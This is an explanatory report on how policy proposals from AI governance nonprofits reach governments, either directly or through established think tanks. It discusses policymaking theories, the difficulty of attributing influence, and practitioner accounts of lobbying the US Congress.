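# How policy proposals from AI governance research organisations reach government: direct routes and handoff through established think tanks

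## The organisations, the decision-makers and the two routes

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people build and use artificial intelligence. Over roughly the past ten years, a number of nonprofit research organisations have made it their main subject. Some of their writing consists of policy proposals, which are recommendations that specify which public body should do what, and under what authority. One example is a recommendation that the US Commerce Department pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, under a new section of the export control statute. A call for governments to take AI security seriously is too vague to be a policy proposal in this sense.

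A proposal can take the direct route, in which its authors or their own organisation present it to officials and legislators. It can also go by handoff, in which an established think tank takes up a specialist organisation's proposal, develops it and presents it to government. Uptake occurs when a recognisable part of the proposal later appears in a bill, rule, order or official programme. Whether a particular organisation caused the uptake is a separate question and much harder to answer.

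### Specialist groups and established think tanks

The organisations that mainly study how AI should be governed (specialist groups, for short) are mostly young and mostly depend on philanthropy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) moved from Oxford to London in April 2025. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended the year with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30, and spent $11.9 million, nearly double the year before. Its researchers have estimated how far AI might help a lone bioterrorist, forecast how many models will cross the computing thresholds that regulators use, and compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Its money comes from Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), two other philanthropic funders and individual donors.

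In the United States, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works closer to the detail of pending legislation. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists eight major reports, ten new staff and 29 fellows chosen from more than 5,600 applicants. IAPS takes no money from for-profit companies. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.9 million for it in January 2024 and added $828,049 that April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research and consults for governments. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its core team grew from 20 to 28 during the year, and its director advised the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Future Society, which works in the US and Europe, is smaller, with 2024 expenses of $1.9 million according to Kindora's *Future Society Inc*, a digest of US tax filings. It both develops governance mechanisms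 and advocates for them, according to *The Future Society*, an entry on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist.

Some groups of the same generation cover more than AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), in Whitehall, works on extreme risks from both AI and biotechnology, and on its *About* page it offers the British government "extra hands". Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million for CLTR over three years and promised to match up to £3 million more from other donors. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in Brussels, runs four programmes, one of them on advanced AI. CFG's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records spending of €7.28 million and the equivalent of 35 full-time staff.

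An established think tank, by contrast, works on many subjects and had standing with government before AI became a major issue. RAND is the largest example. It dates from the 1940s, and its sponsors include US federal agencies, state and local governments and allied foreign governments. It also runs four federally funded research centres and a graduate school. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of government contractors, puts its revenue at $263 million, including $171 million from defence. That is about 22 times what GovAI spent in 2025. RAND's 2024 annual report (RAND, 2025) highlights work on overcharges in Covid relief, a cheap way to prevent childhood deaths from diarrhoea, and a security framework for AI systems. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) covers a similar range of subjects on a smaller scale. Its *Annual Report 2025* mentions work on sustainability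 rules, digital policy and capital markets.

Covering many subjects helps an established think tank mainly through the contacts it brings. A committee aide who has relied on an institute's defence budget figures for ten years will probably open its email about AI. A specialist group may know far more about AI but still have to explain who it is. The think tank also risks more by making a bad recommendation, because an error on AI could damage trust in its work on every other subject. This gives officials some reason to take its name as a sign that somebody checked the proposal.

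The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, is hard to classify as either a specialist group or an established think tank. It began in 2019, and by its third year a grant agreement with its main funder had raised its total funding to more than $100 million. Its age and income make it look like a specialist group. But it is part of a school of foreign service, and CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes teams on biotechnology, the technical workforce and Chinese technology transfer as well as AI, with testimony to committees of both the House and the Senate. CSET also had an audience in Washington some years before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream political subject. Its classification depends on what it is doing, since its analysts use the direct route when they brief Congress on a recommendation of their own but take part in a handoff when they develop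 a proposal from GovAI and take it to government.

RAND is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Nobody disputes its standing, but its AI researchers do much the same work as those at a specialist group, so RAND develops many of its AI proposals and takes them to government itself, without a handoff. The organisations' leadership also overlaps. Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, was CSET's founding director, and Helen Toner, CSET's interim head as of its 2025 report, sits on GovAI's board.

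### Who can act on a proposal

Who can act on a proposal depends on the authority it requires. Changing a statute requires legislators. In the US Congress any member can introduce a bill, though the person who reads the proposal is usually a staffer who also covers several other subjects. Committee staff, who work for the chair or the senior member of the minority party, are more specialised. They help decide which bills get a hearing and what text the committee votes on. In Britain and the European Union the executive writes most of the important bills, so a proposal for a new law usually goes first to a ministry or to the European Commission, and legislators propose amendments later.

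Inside the executive, civil servants write the options papers and draft the rules, and they tend to stay when ministers leave. Political advisers judge whether a minister can accept a recommendation politically. In Brussels this is the job of a commissioner's cabinet, a small personal staff. CFG's biotechnology team met the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis about the coming Biotech Act. Regulators can sometimes act without a new law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can rewrite many of its own rules.

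Most of these people are short of time, and the public bodies devoted to AI are short of staff. LawAI (2026) puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly $10 million, which is less than GovAI spent in 2025. It also notes that this centre, the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute each run on less per year than the €190 million Meta reportedly offered a single researcher. These shortages give officials a reason to accept outside help, but also make them selective about whose work they read.

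### From research to a decision

The work outside government ranges from abstract to applied. Strategy research identifies high-level goals, such as making the world safer by preventing the theft of the most capable AI models. Tactics research turns a goal into a plan, such as giving governments early warning of thefts. Policy development turns the plan into a specific request in language an official can use, which requires settling loopholes, definitions and deadlines. Advocacy means persuading decision-makers to adopt the request, which includes working out who should ask whom, and when. Implementation is what civil servants or companies do after the decision.

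In practice people move back and forth along this line. A meeting with an official may show that the agency lacks the legal power researchers assumed it had, and they then have to redo the policy development. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on LawAI's website, found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. Groups such as IAPS have since moved a good way towards the applied end.

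A decision inside a central government department typically goes through eight stages:

1. Identification: somebody notices an issue.
2. Oxygen: researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it with reports, press releases and round tables.
3. Monitoring: officials start to follow it and discuss whether to take it higher.
4. Escalation: officials write to senior leaders about it.
5. Steer: the leaders tell them to drop it, keep watching or bring options.
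6. Advice: officials set out the options and recommend one.
7. Decision: the leader chooses.
8. Implementation: officials draft the law, write the business case or open a consultation.

A published paper has its influence mostly in the first two stages, and some practitioners argue for approaching government much later in the sequence, with finished advice or a draft bill. The sequence fits a ministry better than a legislature, where one keen member can go from a first meeting to a bill with few steps in between.

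### One proposal by both routes

Under an invented proposal, companies that hold the weights of the most capable AI models (the numbers that make a trained model work) would have to report any theft or attempted theft to BIS within three days. Congress would give the bureau the power to require this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The direct route starts when two researchers at a specialist group publish a 40-page paper and condense it into a two-page memo. A former colleague introduces them to a legislative assistant who works for a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. The assistant asks what the proposal would cost, which companies will object and whether BIS has anyone to read the reports. The researchers can't answer the last question, so they call the bureau, learn that the relevant team is tiny, and narrow the reporting duty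 to a handful of developers. They return with suggested wording, which would be called model legislation if it were a complete bill. The member likes it, the House's own lawyers redraft it, and the member introduces it. Committee staff then decide whether it gets a vote or goes into a larger bill. The researchers remain available throughout to defend the three-day deadline.

Lobbying is the part of advocacy that the law defines and limits. US tax law restricts how much a charity may press legislators to support a specific bill. It gives charities more freedom to publish balanced analysis and to give advice that a committee has requested in writing.

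In the handoff route, the same paper reaches a senior fellow in the trade and security programme of an established think tank. She thinks the idea is sound but the framing is wrong for Congress, so she recasts it as a measure against foreign espionage. She adds a cost estimate and finds a former BIS official to say publicly that the bureau could run the scheme. Companies at her workshop complain about the three-day deadline, so she extends it to ten. The think tank publishes her version and thanks the original authors in the acknowledgements. She then briefs committee staff she has known since an earlier fight over semiconductor rules. One of them invites her to testify, and the bill that follows includes the ten-day deadline.

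The direct route depends on an introduction and the researchers' persistence, but it lets them keep control of the details. Handoff depends on the relationship between the two organisations and on the think tank's older relationship with the committee. The researchers may get a better hearing for the idea but lose the part they cared about most. If the original paper showed that companies can destroy the evidence within a week, a ten-day deadline in the bill defeats the purpose, and counting the bill as a success for the specialist group would overstate what the group achieved.

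### The forms handoff takes

The lightest form of handoff is citation, where a think tank uses a specialist group's proposal in its own paper and footnotes it. In co-authorship, people from both organisations write the paper together and both names go on the cover. A think tank can also commission the work, paying a specialist group or one of its researchers to write something for it to publish or present. In adoption, the think tank publishes the proposal under its own name, perhaps after changing it enough that its staff regard it as theirs.

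Real cases don't always fit one category. Sam Manning of GovAI wrote a paper on how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published it. GovAI also lists the paper among its own outputs. This is a sort of handoff from a specialist group to a think tank, but without a co-author. Joint affiliations also make the categories harder to separate. Markus Anderljung, for example, is GovAI's director of policy and research and an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security.

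Influence through handoff is hard to trace. A footnote is easy to find but may mean very little, since an author can cite a paper and ignore its advice. Adoption may be the most complete form of handoff, yet it can leave no public trace of where the idea came from.

### The problem of attribution

Attributing uptake to an organisation means showing that it would not have happened without that organisation's work. Organisations have reason to claim more than they can show, because they depend on grants and donations, and many donors want to fund influence. IAPS ends its year in review with a request for donations, and GovAI prints donation links in its annual report. Organisations can also overclaim without being dishonest, because staff remember the meetings they attended and seldom hear about others.

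IAPS reports that its recommendations are reflected in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, in the passages on research priorities and on location verification (checking where an exported chip has ended up). It also reports that two bills in Congress incorporate its research: the Chip Security Act, on location verification, and Stop Stealing Our Chips, on a whistleblower programme at BIS. Owen Daniels of CSET told BBC News that parts of the same Action Plan looked "quite promising in terms of recommendations that we previously made to the government". The plan may well resemble what both organisations had recommended, but the resemblance does not show what it would have contained without their recommendations.

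CFG's case is easier to assess because the organisation is open about the dates. It says its January 2025 blueprint for a "CERN for AI", a large shared European research centre, "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, had already suggested the idea in 2024, before CFG wrote the blueprint, so the blueprint can't be its source. The blueprint may still have raised the idea's priority, but the dates are equally consistent with CFG choosing a subject that was already gaining attention. CFG also makes a smaller but better claim, that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report referred to some of CFG's thinking on AI and jobs. Anyone can check this, although a reference shows only that officials knew of the work, not that it changed their minds.

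Officials could settle some of these questions but rarely do. A bill or an options paper passes through many people, and the person who signs it may not know where a paragraph came from. Those who do know have little reason to say so, because crediting an outside group invites the accusation that it wrote the policy, and politicians like to present ideas as their own. Some of the contact is also confidential. GovAI held its 2025 Paris reception and its round table on Britain's place in international AI under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. *Advanced AI Governance* reports that a significant portion of the field's key work is unpublished. A search of public documents will therefore miss some cases of influence, and will also turn up some false ones.

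A law can match an earlier paper's proposal without having been influenced by it. The researchers and lawmakers may have read the same news and talked to the same experts, or the researchers may have learned what officials were planning and written to fit. Manning's Labor Department paper, for instance, was meant to help the department carry out a task the Action Plan had already given it, so any later move in that direction would be partly due to the plan, whether or not anybody read the paper.

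A recommendation can also match government policy by luck. Suppose a group makes 40 recommendations in a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of matching something a government does anyway. The group should expect four matches even if it has no influence. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. An annual report that lists only the matches will make the group look influential.

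Asking "would it have happened anyway?" can also give groups too little credit. If two groups press for the same clause and either would have been enough, the test credits neither, even if the clause would not have appeared if both had stayed out. Handoff can lead to double counting instead. The specialist group may have been needed for the idea and the think tank to get it heard in government. Each can then truthfully say that the law would not exist without it, and a funder who adds up the two claims will count one law twice.

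## What theories of policymaking predict about direct contact and intermediaries

Political scientists have studied for decades why governments act on some proposals and ignore others. Little of their work concerns AI, and few of them compare authors who present a proposal themselves with authors who hand it to someone else. But each of the main theories describes a mechanism that usually implies which route should do better, and when. These predictions can be compared with real cases, which is useful when the participants' own claims can't show who caused what.

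### Multiple streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the multiple streams framework in 1984. Its central idea, as Signé explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), is that three processes run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as one the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often long before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. A proposal gets a serious hearing when the three come together in a "policy window", which may open because of a crisis or somebody's deliberate effort. Kingdon called the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs. They can be lobbyists, campaigners or researchers whom the public never hears of.

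If thieves copied the weights of a leading AI model and newspapers found out, Congress might be eager to pass a reporting law for a few weeks. A group that only then started writing its paper would miss this policy window, so having a finished proposal matters more than the choice of route. But the route affects speed. A think tank needs time to read a proposal, revise it and clear it for publication, so a handoff should work best before the window opens. Once it is open, a specialist group that already knows the right committee aide would do better to call that aide directly.

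Kingdon mainly explained how subjects get onto the agenda, and later writers have tried to explain what happens next. In a version by Herweg and colleagues, which Signé describes, a problem and a solution first join to produce a worked-out proposal, which then has to pass through a separate "decision window" where party politics and veto powers matter. In Øvald's revision, the first window yields only a commitment to do something, and people who build coalitions and bargain dominate the second. On this account, a specialist group can do well by itself early on but will probably want a politically experienced partner later.

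The usual complaint about the framework is that almost any law can look, in hindsight, like three streams meeting. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) add that Kingdon leaves it unclear who the actors in each stream are. This gap matters here because choosing a route means choosing who should act. Signé reports attempts to make the framework testable, with indicators such as technical feasibility, budgetary cost and organised opposition, but these bear more on which proposals succeed than on who should take them to government.

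### Legislative subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if the point of lobbying is to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that legislators want to do more than their time, staff and knowledge allow, and that lobbyists supply the missing labour. "Lobbying" here means nearly any help that an outside group gives a legislator's office, including much that the law doesn't count as lobbying.

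In Hall and Deardorff's "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between one issue and everything else. Outside help gives her more effort to spend but doesn't change her preferences. Suppose two offices each have 40 staff hours a week, and one spends 4 of them on AI while the other spends 20. A group gives each office a briefing that saves 10 hours. If both offices keep dividing their time in the same proportions, as the model assumes, the first spends one extra hour on AI and the second spends five. The rest of the saved time goes to other issues. The group therefore gets more work on AI by helping its strongest ally.

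Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, because the help is useful only if the legislator's office also puts in work. For example, a researcher may offer to help draft an amendment, but an aide has to work on it with her. Each hour the office spends on AI then achieves more, so it shifts time to AI from other subjects.

Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that like-minded legislators will welcome direct contact from specialist groups, even those with no votes or campaign money to offer, because legislators' offices lack research and drafting support. The best target is an ally with power over the agenda, such as a committee chair. An established think tank adds most when it has political knowledge that the specialists don't, such as which members are wavering or which procedure might get the bill to a vote. Its ability to persuade should matter less. Hall and Deardorff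 expect lobbyists to try direct persuasion mainly when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, and those conditions rarely occur together.

The theory requires that a legislator can tell when a group shares her aims. Hall and Deardorff think this is rarely difficult, because testimony and press releases put most groups' positions on record, and a lobbyist caught lying loses access. But a specialist group founded three years ago may have hardly any record, so someone the office already trusts may have to vouch for it. Hall and Deardorff also concede that two parties can share an objective and disagree about the policy. For example, a member who wants tighter export controls may be happy with a ten-day reporting deadline when the researchers needed a three-day one. The model does not cover civil servants, who have less freedom to choose causes.

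### Epistemic communities

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992) set the standard definition of an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Their influence comes from uncertainty, because officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their country's interests are and so turn to people who can explain the problem. If members then take jobs inside government agencies, their influence can outlast the original question.

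*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) describes a case in which experts on trade in services persuaded governments to include the subject in trade negotiations, although governments had at first regarded liberalisation as risky. The experts' influence declined once governments accepted the idea.

Cross also condensed earlier studies into five sets of conditions under which such networks tend to persuade. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied them to AI researchers, engineers and campaigners in the United States and Europe. He worked at a Cambridge research centre that was part of the community he was assessing, but his judgements were specific enough to check.

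| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Met: AI was new, complex and increasingly prominent | Complexity would last, but novelty would fade |
| Experts have access to decision-makers and can anticipate other players | Met: for example, they anticipated national positions in talks on autonomous weapons | Access would probably continue |
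| Respected data exist and the experts' aims fit existing norms | Largely met: there were figures on bias and error rates | Data would improve, except on weapons nobody had yet used |
| Experts act early or in a technical phase | Met: they shaped the 2015 debate and then national principles | Harder, as the terms of debate became fixed |
| Experts are credible and more cohesive than their rivals | Fairly well met | Uncertain, especially on military work |

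Belfield concluded that the community's window of influence "may be shrinking" but was unlikely to close. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) supports Belfield's account of the early years, finding that experts rather than the public mostly drove the emerging US agenda. Belfield's forecast that the terms of debate would become fixed has held up reasonably well. With an AI Action Plan in place and bills on chip tracking before Congress, a group now has to fit its proposal to decisions officials have already partly made. AI policy has lost less of its novelty than he expected because new capabilities keep raising new questions, though he allowed for that possibility.

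These theories imply that the choice of route depends mostly on the stage of the debate. While a question is new and technical, officials need direct contact with experts, and an intermediary may only get in the way. Once parties have taken sides, expertise carries less weight and a partner with political standing becomes more useful.

Critics doubt that expertise explains the influence experts have on policy. Cross reports the objection that Haas's theory assumes experts have access to policymakers, and another, from Sebenius and Dunlop, that experts succeed only by joining a political coalition and bargaining like everybody else. In Haas's own collection, Ikenberry's study of post-war economic planning found that experts reached agreement only on matters that were not politically contested. Dunlop also observed that, two decades after Haas formulated the theory, there were still relatively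 few studies of it.

### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier, another American political scientist, developed the advocacy coalition framework from the 1980s onwards. Its unit of study is the coalition, a group of legislators, officials, researchers, campaigners and journalists who share basic beliefs about a policy and work together for a decade or more. In his account, members rarely give up those beliefs but do change their minds about details. Policy changes slowly as coalitions learn, or abruptly when an election or another outside event changes which coalition has the most power.

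A handoff within a coalition should be easy because the think tank and the specialist group already want much the same thing, but it may not extend the proposal's reach very far. Handing the proposal to a think tank in an opposing coalition is much harder, though it could reach officials who would have ignored the specialist group. Either way, officials can tell from the choice of partner which side the proposal is on.

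In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) tested how much the messenger's politics matter. They sent Spanish municipalities the same evidence that improving a town's Wikipedia page attracts tourists, then tracked changes to the pages. The experiment covered 5,678 municipalities. Some received the evidence from a think tank that shared the local government's politics, some from a think tank on the opposite side, and some from a researcher at a foreign institution with no obvious politics. Others received newspaper articles, and a control group received nothing.

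Evidence from an aligned source raised adoption by more than 65 per cent relative to the control group. Evidence from an opposed source had no significant effect, so handing a proposal to the wrong partner could achieve little more than not sending it at all. A brief from the neutral institution had about half the effect of one from an aligned think tank, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish it from either the aligned think tanks or the control group. Officials chose to read the evidence at similar rates whoever had sent it. In a follow-up survey experiment with 1,600 policymakers, those who heard from an opposed think tank revised their beliefs much less than the others did, which suggests that the source matters mainly after people have read the message. However, editing a web page takes little effort and is unlikely to provoke opposition, so these results may not apply to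 a bill that imposes duties on large companies.

Sabatier's framework suits old disputes better than new ones because researchers need years of evidence to identify a coalition, and AI policy has few years to draw on. The sides also change with the issue. A legislator who wants to stop chip smuggling may oppose any obligation on American developers, so a specialist group could belong to different coalitions for different chapters of the same report. The analysis can also become circular if researchers infer people's beliefs from their positions and then use those beliefs to explain the positions.

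### Two communities and knowledge brokers

Nathan Caplan's 1979 explanation emphasises culture more than politics. As *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* summarises it, academics and policymakers form two poorly connected communities with their own rules, languages and rewards. Academics gain by being original and careful about exceptions, while officials need usable answers quickly. This divide led to the later idea of knowledge brokers, people or organisations that translate between the two communities. García-Hombrados and colleagues treat think tanks as knowledge brokers.

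If the gap is wide, handing a proposal to an established think tank should help. But a specialist group that writes two-page memos and suggests statutory wording has already done much of the translation, and a second translator might only add errors. The theory therefore predicts that handoff helps abstract research more than fully developed policy proposals.

One objection is that many people have worked in both research and government and understand the language of each. Another is that officials may understand a paper but dislike its conclusion. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* notes general agreement that the supply of academic research far exceeds demand, but no agreement about why.

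Brokers can also reduce a study's credibility. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, political scientist Carey Doberstein describes asking policy staff in the government of British Columbia to rate the credibility of research excerpts, with the authors' names switched for half of them. The odds of a higher rating nearly quadrupled when an excerpt on the minimum wage from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, appeared under the names of University of Toronto academics. They fell by 68 per cent when a paper by Toronto economists appeared under the name of a left-leaning think tank.

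These results are limited evidence against handoff. Both think tanks have well-known politics, so staff could guess what they would say about the topics, minimum wages and income splitting. The staff rated academics highest, think tanks next and research-based advocacy groups last. An independent specialist group is usually not a university, and if officials regard it as an advocacy group, using a think tank's name would raise its credibility.

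### What officials do with research

An official can accept a paper from either route without letting it change the decision. In 1979, Carol Weiss, an American scholar of evaluation, listed seven meanings of "using" research, which later writers often reduce to three. Instrumental use means a finding helps somebody choose between options. Conceptual use means research gradually changes how people think about a subject, perhaps without their remembering where the idea came from. Tactical use means officials cite or commission research for reasons unrelated to its content, such as deflecting criticism. An agency might, for example, order a study of model theft to delay regulation.

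People who write policy proposals usually hope for instrumental use, which Weiss thought was rare. According to AcaWiki's summary of her article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she called the expectation that commissioned research would settle decisions "wildly optimistic". Instrumental use requires someone facing a definite decision that depends on information, and findings that are clear, arrive in time and don't offend strong political interests. The studies that did have a direct effect mostly influenced narrow, low-level decisions. The design of a reporting form at an export control bureau is therefore a more promising target than whether to license AI developers.

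Direct contact suits instrumental use, since the official can question the people who did the work. Conceptual use depends on many people repeating an idea, so intermediaries help. For tactical use, an official may value a paper only for the name on its cover, and an established think tank has the better reputation. A bill that cites a think tank's version of a proposal might therefore reflect a decision its sponsor had already made. Weiss also described research as ammunition for people with settled views, which is roughly what Hall and Deardorff call helping an ally. A later trial in the US Congress measured the instrumental, conceptual and tactical uses separately.

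### Why a known source can beat a better argument

An official with ten minutes to read a memo on model security can't check its claims. She can judge whether it is convincing and look at who sent it, and she may be right to give the sender more weight.

Suppose 70 per cent of the proposals from a think tank she knows are sound, against 30 per cent of those from groups she has never heard of. On a quick read a sound proposal convinces her 80 per cent of the time. An unsound one convinces her 50 per cent of the time, because its authors write well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a convincing memo from an unknown group is sound is

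0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

For an unconvincing memo from the think tank it is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.48.

She is more likely to be right if she backs the weaker argument from the source she knows. If she had a day and a technical colleague to help, sound proposals might convince her 95 per cent of the time and unsound ones only 10 per cent. The probability that the unknown group's convincing memo is sound would then rise to about 0.80, and the probability for the think tank's unconvincing memo would fall to about 0.11. A source's reputation matters most to readers who can't check the content. This suggests taking a technical proposal directly to expert staff, and looking for an intermediary when the reader is a generalist.

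The think tank risks the track record behind that 70 per cent. If the reporting scheme proves unworkable, committee staff will blame the institute that brought it to them, even if the acknowledgements credit someone else. The fellow who sponsors the proposal can't always check the technical claims, so she has to trust the specialist group much as the official trusts her. She has good reason to decline most of what she sees, to prefer authors she has worked with, and to cut anything she couldn't defend at a hearing. The changes that make a proposal safe for her to sponsor may also make it less useful.

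### A numerical comparison

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from data. A specialist group that goes to Congress itself has a 0.10 chance of access, meaning a proper hearing from somebody who can act. Given access, the chance of action is 0.20. If it tries a handoff instead, the think tank adopts the proposal with probability 0.15, then gets access with probability 0.60, and action follows with probability 0.50. Revision leaves 0.70 of the proposal's original value. The expected value of each route, as a share of the value of the full proposal, is then:

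- Direct: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020
- Handoff: 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.0315

Handoff is worth about 1.6 times as much as direct contact, even though the think tank turns the proposal down 85 per cent of the time. The break-even adoption chance, *a*, satisfies *a* × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.020, so *a* = 0.020 / 0.21, or about 0.095. If the think tank is less likely than that to adopt the proposal, the group should approach government directly. The other thresholds can be found in the same way, by changing one figure at a time.

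| Assumption | Value used | Direct route is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank adopts the proposal | 0.15 | below 0.095 |
| Think tank gets access | 0.60 | below 0.381 |
| Action follows the think tank's approach | 0.50 | below 0.317 |
| Share of value that survives revision | 0.70 | below 0.444 |
| Specialist group gets access | 0.10 | above 0.158 |
| Action follows the group's approach | 0.20 | above 0.315 |

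Smaller changes can together reverse the ranking. If the chance of adoption is 0.12 and 0.55 of the value survives, handoff falls to 0.0198, just below the direct route.

The group's own access probably varies most from case to case. With a legislator who already wants the policy and is short of staff, as in Hall and Deardorff's theory, it might be 0.50, which would make the direct route worth 0.10, over three times the value of handoff. If a policy window is already open, the value of handoff must be multiplied by the chance that the window will still be open when the think tank has finished. If that chance is below about 0.63, the group should approach government itself right away. The surviving value can also fall sharply, as with the ten-day deadline that gives companies time to destroy the evidence of a theft.

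A group can also offer the proposal to the think tank first and go to Congress itself if the think tank refuses. The expected value is then 0.0315 + 0.85 × 0.020 = 0.0485, which is higher than that of either route alone. This assumes that waiting for an answer has no downside, and that the think tank didn't refuse because of a flaw that officials would also notice.

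## What practitioners report about taking proposals to government

Most of the evidence about how the direct route works comes from people who took it and wrote about it, usually on forums whose readers already worry about AI risk. Some of these writers were raising money at the time. Their accounts are fairly reliable on procedure, such as what staff ask for and which documents they want, because the writers gain little by getting this wrong and mostly agree with each other. The accounts are much less reliable on influence, because a visitor to a legislator's office sees only one side of the process and people whose emails got no answer rarely write about it.

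### From a cold email to a draft bill

In May and June 2023 Akash, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff about the risks of advanced AI. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash and hath, another user of the forum LessWrong, describes how he did it. Akash had hardly any policy experience. He asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice and found that most had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One prominent person told him not to go.

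Akash found offices by sending a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy, mentioning his employer and the comments he was preparing for a Commerce Department agency. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Only about 10 per cent of offices were thinking of introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. One reader objected that he had said nothing about committees, whose chairs have far more control over legislation than most members. The reader added that the least powerful members' offices are the easiest to get into. Akash agreed, in the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, that committees are extremely important. If the reader was right about access, the number of meetings a group holds is a poor measure of its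 influence.

Akash typically began meetings by asking whether the staffer had questions or wanted to hear about his work. Staffers usually wanted him to start, so he introduced himself, outlined a few ideas for regulation and paused. They then asked about extinction, deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China.

He came to regret his paperwork, because his comments for the agency ran to more than 20 pages and he didn't start bringing a one-page summary until halfway through the trip. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* provides a more complete set of documents, with a four-page briefing to leave with the office and a one-page cheat sheet for the speaker. The briefing covers who is worried, how fast AI is improving and how systems have misbehaved, then proposes a policy framework based on existing national security powers.

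Many staffers also asked Akash whether he had draft legislation. He didn't, and he thinks they would have taken him more seriously if he had. The draft needn't be perfect, because staff usually send bills to their chamber's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put them into proper statutory form. Somebody else still has to decide which agency does what.

Afterwards Akash sent everyone his finished comments and wrote personally to the most interested staffers. Because staffers are polite to almost everybody, he gave more weight to responses that took effort. A minority sent him further questions or their own drafts, or introduced him to colleagues. Two introduced him to members of Congress. He found about four staffers, roughly one for every 15 meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill. He thinks finding these allies was most of the value of the trip.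 This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that outside groups get results mainly by helping legislators who already agree with them.

His timing was also unusually good. ChatGPT was six months old, few offices had settled views on AI, and he doubted he could have got nearly as many meetings on another subject. A newcomer who sent the same email in 2026 would compete with many more people.

### The Center for AI Policy

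The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to turn this kind of outreach into a permanent operation. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, became executive director, and by January 2025 CAIP had ten staff, including two lobbyists. CAIP's account is not fully independent of Akash's, because Akash introduced its co-founder, Thomas Larsen, to friendly staffers and helped draft its legislation.

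Its main product was model legislation, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The revised bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to get a private audit. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release. Other sections dealt with liability, data centre security, emergency powers and reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter.

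Staffers often asked which department should run the new office. CAIP studied the organisation charts of the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that writes technical standards. It learned that NIST was not a regulator and did not want to host enforcement, and concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Green-Lowe points out that Senator Mitt Romney proposed one in December 2024.

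Romney's bill did put its review office in Commerce, but that is weak evidence that CAIP influenced it. In April 2024, the month CAIP first published its bill, Romney and three other senators released a framework that already listed Commerce as one possible home for AI oversight. Commerce also contained NIST and the export control bureau, so it was an obvious candidate. Green-Lowe doesn't claim that Romney got the idea from CAIP. The episode is better evidence that drafting a bill taught CAIP something about government that it would not have found in the academic literature.

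CAIP counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years. Green-Lowe said CAIP met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. At that pace, 406 meetings would cover only about 50 people, so either very few staff had that responsibility or CAIP reached that pace late. He reported that three senior offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, but said that naming them would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't check this. None of the three bills passed. CAIP's public endorsements are easier to verify. Three sponsors quoted CAIP in press releases, and it was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help sellers of synthetic DNA vet their customers.

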